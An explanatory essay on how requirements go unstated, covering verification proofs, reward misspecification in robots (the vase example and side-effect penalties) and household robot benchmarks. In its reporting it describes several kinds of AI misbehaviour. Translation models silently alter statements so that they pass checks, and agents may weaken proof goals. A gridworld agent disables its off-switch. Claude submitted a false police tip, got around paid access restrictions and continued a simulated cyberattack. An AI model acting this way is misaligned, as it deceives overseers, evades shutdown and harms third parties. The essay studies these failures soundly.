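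Pilots apply these rules without anyone stating them. When software takes over from the pilot, an engineer has to write them all down, and Rozier calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. Her evidence comes mostly from model checking, in which engineers give a computer a model of the system, M, and a formula stating a requirement, φ. The computer searches everything that M can do for a case that violates φ. If there is none, M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. This result is reliable only if M describes the system accurately and φ expresses what the engineers intended.

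In one study of an automated air traffic control system, preparing the inputs took more than 100 person-hours, and the checking took less than 10 hours of computer time. A larger study needed over 1,000 person-hours to prepare 1,620 checks, which ran for about five minutes each, or some 135 hours in total. The person-hours include building the models, so they don't show how long specification alone took. But Rozier reports that finding out the requirements is a huge challenge at NASA too. Some critical systems never had a formal set of requirements. Others have documents that describe how the system works, how it should behave and why it is legal, sometimes all in one sentence.

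Software can detect some bad specifications, such as formulas that contradict each other and formulas that are true for a useless reason. For example, "whenever the fire alarm rings, the robot eventually goes to the door" is true of any robot in a building with no fire alarm. Rozier also describes programs that detect parts of a system that no formula covers. Such a program could have shown that no formula constrained Schiaparelli's altitude, but an engineer would still have had to supply the rule.

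*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) instead places the bottleneck in the human effort of writing proofs. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years. The two views concern different methods. A model checker does its own searching, so most of the human work goes into the inputs. With large programs like seL4, people also had to write the proof, which could easily take more effort than anything else.

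### What the 2026 proofs cover

Language models have now made those proofs much easier to produce, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, trusted checking program will reject it and the model can try again. He expected the difficulty to move to the specification.

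In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this as a kind of guarantee that used to take experts years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

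All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of more or less random inputs to see whether any make it crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the team automatically converted these existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input would make the test fail.

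EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states the exact property proved: each of 239 test programs finishes normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, one type of processor, running in a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux.

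This result is strong because the proofs cover every possible input up to the size limit, while ordinary fuzzing tries only a tiny sample. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed while it was working on the proofs. One bug, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, allowed certain inputs to overflow a block of memory.

The proofs don't establish that the libraries do what they are meant to do. A library for unpacking compressed files that returned an empty file every time would never crash, so it could pass unless an assertion caught the mistake. The team could get its specifications easily because almost every program is required not to crash, and nobody had to ask the people who wrote or used each library what it was for.

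Proving more than this requires a description of the correct output. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. People had written those requirements down decades earlier so that different companies' programs could read the same files. But nobody has published a standard for what a particular bank wants its cash machines to do when the connection fails during a withdrawal.

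Errors of that sort are logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the software's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that accepts the same voucher twice doesn't crash. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Models can evidently guess some unstated rules, though a guess about vouchers may be wrong for a shop that wants customers to reuse them.

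### Language models as translators

A model that can write the proof could perhaps write the specification too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several recent tests of this. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but the examples are specific enough to judge.

The benchmark FaithformBench gave models steps of mathematical reasoning to translate into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some steps were deliberately wrong, such as "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A faithful translation would therefore be false and impossible to prove. One model produced the right formula but added that x was a natural number. No natural number gives 3^x = 5, so the condition never holds, and the statement is true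 for the same reason as the rule about the fire alarm. A proof checker would accept it. All the specialised translation models in the test made silent corrections of this kind, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

Other tests found a similar gap between formulas that pass the automatic checks and formulas that mean the right thing:

- An agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The computer accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.
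- Models had to describe real systems in TLA+, a specification language for software with many interacting parts. Their specifications scored nearly 100% on grammar and about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Asked to describe one particular program, Claude more or less reproduced the textbook version of the method that the program uses.
- Models writing specifications for programs left out assumptions about the inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Other models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures.

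Other results are better. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research papers, reports that the coding agent Claude Code has high success rates at writing specifications on a benchmark called CLEVER. In CLEVER, the model's specification has to match one that a person wrote beforehand, so somebody had already settled the requirements for each problem. The FaithformBench result is for models trained specially for translation, and the strongest general models may do better. Translation will probably keep improving, since it depends mostly on skill with formal languages and careful reading.

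Even a perfect translator would have to choose among possible formulas for "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office." Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether the important property is that it never corrupts memory, that it never gets stuck, or that items leave in the order they arrived. They warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving, so leaving this decision to the agent is risky.

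People who can't read formulas can still help choose them, because a model checker can produce an example of behaviour that a formula allows. An owner who doesn't understand F(k ∧ F o) could look at the route office, kitchen, office and notice that the robot went to the wrong room first.

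## The vase: a robot that maximises an incomplete goal

To train a robot by reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function that scores what the robot does, instead of giving it a route or a formula that the route must satisfy. The robot learns by trial and error to make its total score as large as possible. Any requirement the engineer forgets to score goes unstated.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that later work has often borrowed. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

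### Four tenths of a point

Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for delivering the box and takes off 0.1 for every step, so that it doesn't waste time. The direct route goes through the vase and takes five steps, while the route round it takes nine.

- Through the vase: 10 − (5 × 0.1) = 9.5
- Round the vase: 10 − (9 × 0.1) = 9.1

The robot breaks the vase to gain 0.4 points. The score doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot loses no points for breaking it, and the same would be true if the vase were an heirloom or if there were fifty of them. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that a goal covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and that the robot may then cause major damage for a tiny advantage. A badly trained robot might never find the shortcut, but it becomes more likely to with further training.

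Knowing more about vases would not change the result. A robot that could predict the crash, the puddle and the owner's reaction would still score 9.5 for the direct route. As with incomplete contracts, knowledge makes a difference only if there is a reason to act on it, and this reward function doesn't give the robot one.

The designer can add a penalty of 5 points for breaking the vase. The direct route then scores 4.5, so the robot no longer takes it. But suppose another route, seven steps long, runs over somebody's laptop. It scores 9.3, which beats the 9.1 for the safe route, so the robot crushes the laptop. A penalty for laptops would fix that, but the electrical sockets and the walls would need penalties too. Amodei and colleagues thought the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

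"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that specifying the robot's goal resembles the frame problem, in which early logic programmers had to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. The robot's designer has to state everything the robot ought to leave unchanged. There is some hope of a general remedy, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, whether the robot is painting or cleaning.

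### Charging for side effects

One remedy is to charge the robot for disturbing its surroundings, whatever it disturbs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as:

task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the robot has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would stop the robot from making an omelette because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty for each broken egg, the robot will still make the omelette if the reward is large enough.

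The baseline is harder to choose than it looks. Krakovna and colleagues compared three on small boards of squares called gridworlds:

- **The world as it was at the start.** The robot then pays for changes that it didn't cause, and it learns to prevent them. In a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it.
- **The world as it would be if the robot had never acted.** In another test, the robot earned points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, it took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt, because without the robot the vase would have broken.
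- **The world as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action.** This "stepwise" baseline avoided both faults. The program also has to look ahead, since a vase that the robot has just put on a moving belt is still whole.

Next comes the measure d. The simplest choice is whether the robot can get back to the baseline, but this makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

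d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The formula then gives the share of all states that the robot has put out of reach.

If the room has 30 squares and we ignore the box, there are 60 states, because the robot can be on any square and the vase can be whole or broken. Breaking the vase makes the 30 states with a whole vase unreachable, which is half the total, so d is 0.5. If β is 2, the penalty is one point, which lowers the direct route's score from 9.5 to 8.5. The robot then goes around the vase, even though the designer never mentioned it.

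By the same arithmetic, the penalty for breaking a vase shrinks as more are broken. In a room with three vases, each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty is 1 point for the first vase, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. If a toddler has already broken two, the robot will smash the last one to save four steps.

### Keeping random goals within reach

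Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra goals and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the designer's reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the highest total score the robot could still achieve on extra goal i after that action, with later points counting slightly less. Dividing by the sum at the bottom keeps the penalty in proportion, and λ sets its weight.

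Surprisingly, the extra goals can be meaningless. Turner and colleagues gave every state a random number of points between 0 and 1, and in one test five such goals were enough to prevent the side effect. A broken vase rules out every state with a whole vase, and even random goals give points to some of those. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier version of relative reachability:

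| What the robot should avoid | Ordinary learning | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing up and down | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
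| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch result depends on the vertical bars in the formula, which penalise gains as well as losses. A robot that disables its switch can achieve more than one that is about to be shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it to disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also keep the robot from making useful changes. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same design choices, so the table is better evidence about those choices than about random goals.

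The weight λ also affects whether the robot finishes. Reaching the target ends the test and every extra goal with it, so a robot that finishes earns 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the robot never finishes.

Both penalties have trouble outside gridworlds. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in a real kitchen. Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing, so a robot driver gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Neither penalty accounts for what people care about. A cleaning robot would be penalised for washing away a stain that nobody can put back, just as it would for washing away a child's chalk drawing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from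 people, which requires some of the work the penalty was meant to save.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner's method to arbitrary scoring functions, so a language model's rating of an action could replace a random goal. It also adjusts λ as the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. A person or another program still has to judge which outcomes are undesirable.

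### The written reward as evidence

A housemate who hears "empty the dishwasher" treats the words as a clue to what the speaker wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, gives a robot a similar attitude to its reward function. The robot assumes that the designer tried the written reward in some training environment and chose it because it led to good behaviour there. As a formula:

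P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

The number k stands for how reliably the designer picks good rewards. The robot can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible true reward is, given the written one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and that the written one produces nearly the best behaviour in training.

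In the experiment, a robot crosses a map to reach a target. The designer's reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lava doesn't appear in training, and the designer forgets about it. A true reward that heavily penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour in training as one that leaves it out, so the written reward is no evidence of whether lava is bad. The robot therefore considers many possible rewards and plans a route that wouldn't be disastrous under any of the likely ones. It goes round the lava, even when its input has no separate label for lava.

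If the vase was not in the training room, this method would probably save it. If the vase was there and the designer overlooked it, the method makes things worse. In training, the written reward led the robot to break the vase. The method assumes that the designer was happy with what happened there, so the robot treats the breakage as evidence that breaking vases is fine. Krakovna and colleagues note that the method can't correct a reward that was already wrong in the training environment. The method also makes the robot cautious about harmless things, because a new doormat is as unfamiliar as lava.

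### What the room already shows

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, uses the state of a room as evidence of what people want, because people have usually been living there for some time before a robot arrives. If a vase is standing unbroken in the middle of the floor, they must have been walking round it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, asks how probable the present state would be under each possible reward:

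P(present state | reward) = the sum of P(history | reward) over all histories that end in the present state

The method assumes that people tend to act in ways that score well on their own reward, though not perfectly. Suppose someone has crossed the room ten times. A person who didn't care about the vase might have had a 1/2 chance of breaking it on each crossing, so the chance of it surviving all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A person who did care would almost certainly have left it whole. Seeing the vase intact therefore favours the explanation that the person cared by about a thousand to one.

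The method can pick up private requirements. If a robot sees the blue mug on the desk and not with the others, it has a clue that the mug belongs there. Shah and colleagues used the method to learn what tasks people would want the robot to do, as well as what it should leave alone.

But a robot can infer people's wishes from the state of a room only where different wishes would have left different traces. An unmarked white carpet suggests that people avoid walking on it, whereas a hard-wearing one would look the same either way. A vase in a corner where nobody walks would be intact whether or not people cared about it. The robot can also mistake what people put up with, such as a week of washing-up in the sink, for what they want. Krakovna and colleagues would expect it to make the sushi mistake too, because this method treats the starting state as the one to preserve.

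Considering every possible history is feasible only in gridworlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to infer from the present state what people probably did. In a physics simulator, their program learned to reproduce a particular skill from a single snapshot of a simulated body performing it. This is a big advance on gridworlds, though a snapshot of one skilled movement is much clearer evidence than the state of a living room.

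### Demonstrations and comparisons

People can also show a robot what they want. In learning from demonstrations, someone carries the box round the vase a few times, and the program either copies the movements or searches for a reward function that would explain them. An inferred reward function can transfer to a new room, but several may explain the same detour, since the person may have been avoiding the vase or keeping the sun out of their eyes.

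Comparisons ask less of people, since they only have to watch two clips and choose the better one. A common formula for the probability that they choose A over B is:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The program adjusts its estimate of the reward, R, until the formula fits people's choices. If people pick the nine-step route 95% of the time over the route that breaks the vase, R has to be about 3 points higher for the nine-step route. The designer's score was 0.4 points lower for the nine-step route than for the route that breaks the vase.

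*Parenting* (2019) shows why having a person choose between clips of an agent's behaviour helps with requirements nobody thought of. In one of its gridworlds, an agent has to water dry plants, which then turn green. If its score is the number of green squares, it will step into a bucket of water that makes the whole garden look green. A person would never prefer the clip showing this, even if they hadn't foreseen it.

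*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, praise and even the state of a room all as choices a person made from a set of options, with better options more likely to be chosen. The hard part is knowing what the options were. For example, people praise or scold a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so a program that counts praise as a fixed number of points will misinterpret their feedback.

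Human judgements are expensive, as Lindner and colleagues point out, and people can judge only what they see. If a clip ends before spilled water reaches a socket, the people judging it won't object to the puddle. The learned reward can also have gaps. Turner and colleagues mention an agent that exploited one in the video game Pong by volleying the ball indefinitely. A robot that has learned not to break vases may still break a laptop, depending on how varied its examples were and how well it generalises from them.

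### From a list of principles to reasons

Language models are an easier source of judgements, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people value. An engineer can use one to write the reward function as program code. The code may well include a penalty for broken objects that the engineer didn't request, but it is still a list, and the robot will give no weight to anything missing from it. A model that scores the robot's behaviour directly can penalise it for crushing a laptop, even if no one had listed laptops. The robot then learns to score well with the model, so mistakes in the scoring become new gaps in the goal.

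Anthropic has used judgements of this kind to train Claude, and published a first "constitution" for the model in 2023. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a plain list of principles, one of which was to prefer whichever answer was the least racist or sexist. The list had a similar weakness to the robot's goal in the vase example. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations, and could go wrong when an instruction didn't specify how to answer a particular prompt.

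In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it as an 84-page text, written primarily for Claude, that tries to instil values by discussing the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

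Reasons can cover more cases than rules. The rule "don't break the vase" covers only the vase, but the reason "these things belong to people who will want to use them again" also covers a laptop. Applying a reason to a new case takes common sense, which the vase robot didn't need to achieve its goal. Language models have much of the necessary knowledge, but training still has to make them act on it.

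### Known and not followed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, gives evidence that this doesn't always work. It describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they happened, so readers can't tell how common such behaviour is. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably.

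The false police tip looks most like a failure of common sense. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a small Claude model was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The request was underspecified, since it evidently didn't exclude pages where a made-up entry could do harm, but any adult would have excluded them. If asked, the model could almost certainly have explained why nobody should invent evidence for the police, so it probably had the knowledge and didn't apply it.

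The workarounds are different because a fee or an access token is a stated requirement. The website's owner has made it clear that nobody should get the data without paying the fee or having a token. A model that finds another way in has encountered the restriction and treated it as an obstacle, much as the robot treats four extra steps. Training that rewards finished tasks and seldom penalises broken rules could produce this habit, although the published cases don't establish that it did.

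The more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 provide clearer evidence. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it more obvious that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but continued the attack.

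## The household robot: language models as a source of common sense

The robot that broke the vase had a score to maximise and no other information about what its owner wanted. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of vases, spills and annoyed owners. Since 2022 engineers have used language models to direct household robots, which work without the fixtures and fences that simplify a factory.

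Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The speaker doesn't name a tool or an action, but presumably wants the drink soaked up with something absorbent before it reaches the carpet. Nearly any adult could infer this, and so can a language model. But a model given only this sentence may also suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one. Besides general knowledge about spills, the robot needs to find out what is in this kitchen and what its arm can do.

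### Useful, and possible here

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, combined the two kinds of information in a system called SayCan. Their robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, had a fixed list of short skills, each with an English label such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". At every step SayCan gives each skill a score:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the request) × P(the skill will succeed, given what the robot sees now)

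The first probability is the one the language model assigns to each label as the next line of a plan. The model doesn't write its own answer, so a vacuum cleaner can't come up unless it is on the list. The second probability comes from a network that the team trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if a skill succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the network's output estimates the skill's chance of success.

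Here is the first choice after the spill, with invented numbers and no sponge in view:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up a sponge that isn't there, but multiplying the scores ranks "find a sponge" highest. The project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows the robot making this correction. The program then adds the chosen step to the plan and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest. In the spill example, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the person, who presumably wiped up the spill.

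Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions, and human raters judged both the plan and the result. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were right and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. So in the real kitchen, about a fifth of the tasks failed because the plan was bad, and another fifth failed despite a good plan. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were right.

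Some of the successes did depend on common sense. When someone who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack, the robot brought water and an apple. The language model of the time failed on other requests, such as "a snack that isn't an apple", and it often ended a long task after bringing one of two objects. Those were mostly weaknesses in handling language, and later models have largely overcome them. Physical execution was a separate problem. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were right, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

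### Models that produce movements

SayCan could only perform the actions on its list. Most current robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces the robot's movements. Engineers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to control a humanoid robot. A large vision-language model looks at the scene and decides what to do next, a vision-language-action model turns that decision into commands, and a fast controller moves the whole body while keeping it balanced. HomeBody's own system leaves out the middle layer and lets OpenAI's GPT Astra call skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. This is close to SayCan's design, but with a much stronger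 model and a memory of where things are. In a kitchen the robot had not seen before, someone told it, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of view, but the system found where that person kept it, a private fact, from images it had stored earlier.

The vision-language-action models have improved quickly. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that can follow unfamiliar commands and use kitchen appliances that were not in its training data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model folded T-shirts with 80% success on a type of robot for which nobody had collected folding data. Experienced operators controlling that robot remotely did about as well on their first attempts.

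Physical Intelligence's new robot model still needs a lot of explanation. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, the company's Sergey Levine says that you can't simply tell it to make toast, but it can do so if someone walks it through the steps. In an early experiment with an air fryer, its success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving their description of the task.

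Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, ran the largest recent trial in real homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that its Helix 2.5 model tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and that an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. Nobody had collected data in those homes beforehand. The success rate was 9% with the same hardware and task data but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Most of the improvement therefore came from examples of how people behave. Learning from such examples is one of the two ways round Polanyi's paradox that Autor described in 2014.

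### Three tests of what the request leaves out

Folding a towel leaves little for the robot to guess. Several benchmarks from 2026 test requests that leave out something important.

**Objects that are not ready to use.** *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark set in simulated kitchens and bathrooms. In about half of the tasks, something is wrong that the instruction doesn't mention: the microwave is already in use, the pan has been used, or the cloth is dirty. "Put cloth into the drawer" counts as done only if the cloth goes in clean.

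ADAPT is an extra module for existing robot programs. Before the robot acts on an object, a vision-language model compares the current view with two reference pictures, one showing that kind of object ready for use and one showing it unavailable. If the object isn't ready, a language model suggests a remedy, such as waiting or washing a cloth, and the robot returns to its original plan afterward. In one task, an ordinary program tried for 797 steps to microwave an egg and failed, but with ADAPT it waited for the microwave and finished in 206.

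On the tasks where something was wrong, in rooms the programs had not seen in training, the results were:

| Program | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| CAPEAM, an existing program | 6% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 28% |
| CAPEAM with simple rules and the true state of every object | 46% |

The rules in the last row needed no subtle judgement, but they relied on the simulator for information such as whether the cloth was dirty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is recognising an object's state from a picture, rather than planning what to do about it. Even with the simulator's information, more than half of the tasks failed. ADAPT runs its check only for kinds of object that its designers already knew could be unavailable, so someone still had to anticipate that a microwave might be.

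**Goals that nobody states.** *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the problem of physically moving objects. In its benchmark, FullHome, the robot receives a request and a description of the entire house, and replies with a list of skills that the simulator carries out reliably as long as each step is possible. In the paper's opening example, a grandmother expecting a call from her grandson tells the robot that a storm is blowing rain into her office, and asks it to get her cup and the small table ready in there. She doesn't ask it to shut the window, wipe the table or wash the cup, but the robot is supposed to do all three, and to wipe the table before putting the cup on it.

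FullHome has 400 such tasks. Some require only the right final state. The others also require certain steps in a certain order, much like the ordered visits in the catalogue of patrol missions. Li and colleagues first gave models the whole house description and asked for a plan. They then tried their own method, TaskGround, in which the model picks out the relevant objects, works out the goals, and leaves the individual steps to a fixed program. GPT-5 did best overall, and it completed these shares of the tasks in two simulators:

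| | VirtualHome, final state | VirtualHome, with order | BEHAVIOR, final state | BEHAVIOR, with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning directly | 45.5% | 26.0% | 46.2% | 31.4% |
| With TaskGround | 73.5% | 46.0% | 64.6% | 51.4% |

None of these failures were physical errors, such as dropping a cup. In VirtualHome, GPT-5 with TaskGround recovered 91% of the hidden conditions in the final-state tasks, but only 67% in the tasks where order mattered. Part of the improvement came from household rules that the team had written in advance, such as closing an appliance before switching it on. In one example, the model's plan was to put a dirty cup in the dishwasher and start it without shutting the door, and a rule added the missing step. Cyc's staff wrote down the same kind of facts. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may need fewer of these rules.

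Some of the hidden goals are also a matter of opinion. A grandmother who wants her tea quickly might not care whether anyone wipes the table.

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026, using a simulated copy of a real home, varied to make 50 layouts. Some tests isolate a single ability. For example, to show that it can work out which drink suits a person's stated tastes, the robot only has to touch the right one. Other tests give explicit instructions and score how well the robot handles objects. Four open-ended scenarios combine these skills: preparing dinner, hosting guests, getting ready to leave and tidying a room. In these, the robot gets no list of tasks, so it has to look around and decide what needs doing.

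The scores below are out of 100. Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) and Antigravity CLI (running Gemini 4 Argon) are coding agents that control the robot by writing short programs. InternVLA-A1.5 is a vision-language-action model.

| System | Choosing the right object | Finding what needs doing | Handling objects as instructed | Open-ended scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5 alone | 10.8 | 0.7 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
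| Codex alone | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.4 | 8.4 |
| Antigravity CLI alone | 80.0 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 9.8 |
| Codex and InternVLA-A1.5 together | 73.3 | 37.2 | 42.5 | 15.4 |

In the best system, Codex writes code to bring the gripper close to an object and can then let the vision-language-action model finish the grasp. This system still earned only about 15% of the available points in the open-ended scenarios. Mao and colleagues found that the planners often chose suitable tasks but then got stuck on one and kept retrying it. The simulator doesn't seem to explain the low score, because Codex did slightly worse on a matching set of tests with a real robot.

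### Act, ask or refuse

A robot can also ask about what it can't work out. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, collected pairs of nearly identical kitchen instructions to test whether a program can tell when it needs to ask. They call an instruction unambiguous if a person with ordinary knowledge of the world could carry it out in that kitchen without asking anything, so common sense should be enough for only one instruction in each pair. People don't always agree on which instructions are ambiguous. In a later study, Derner checked 80 of them without seeing the labels and disagreed with 10 of the labels.

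A language model can simply state whether it is sure, but it is often confident and wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when its confidence is high enough. In their example someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The method, which they named KnowNo, works like this:

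1. The language model lists four possible next steps. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect a few hundred similar situations and label the right answer in each. For every situation they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
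3. They choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. With N situations, the cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 situations and a failure rate of 15%, that is the 341st score.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

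Suppose the 341st score is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, it is the only option left, and the robot uses it without asking. As long as new situations resemble the labelled ones, the remaining options will include the right answer at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because the robot then asks more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

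In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked fruit and eggs and disliked sweets, but the robot was told only some of these preferences. Without help, 41% of its plans were right. With KnowNo set to a target of 75%, 76% were right, but the robot had to ask at least one question in 92% of trials. Having to ask isn't really a failure of common sense, because nobody can deduce another person's taste in food.

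The guarantee covers only which action the robot chooses, not whether it succeeds in carrying it out. In an office kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time and completed 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and that the person answers accurately.

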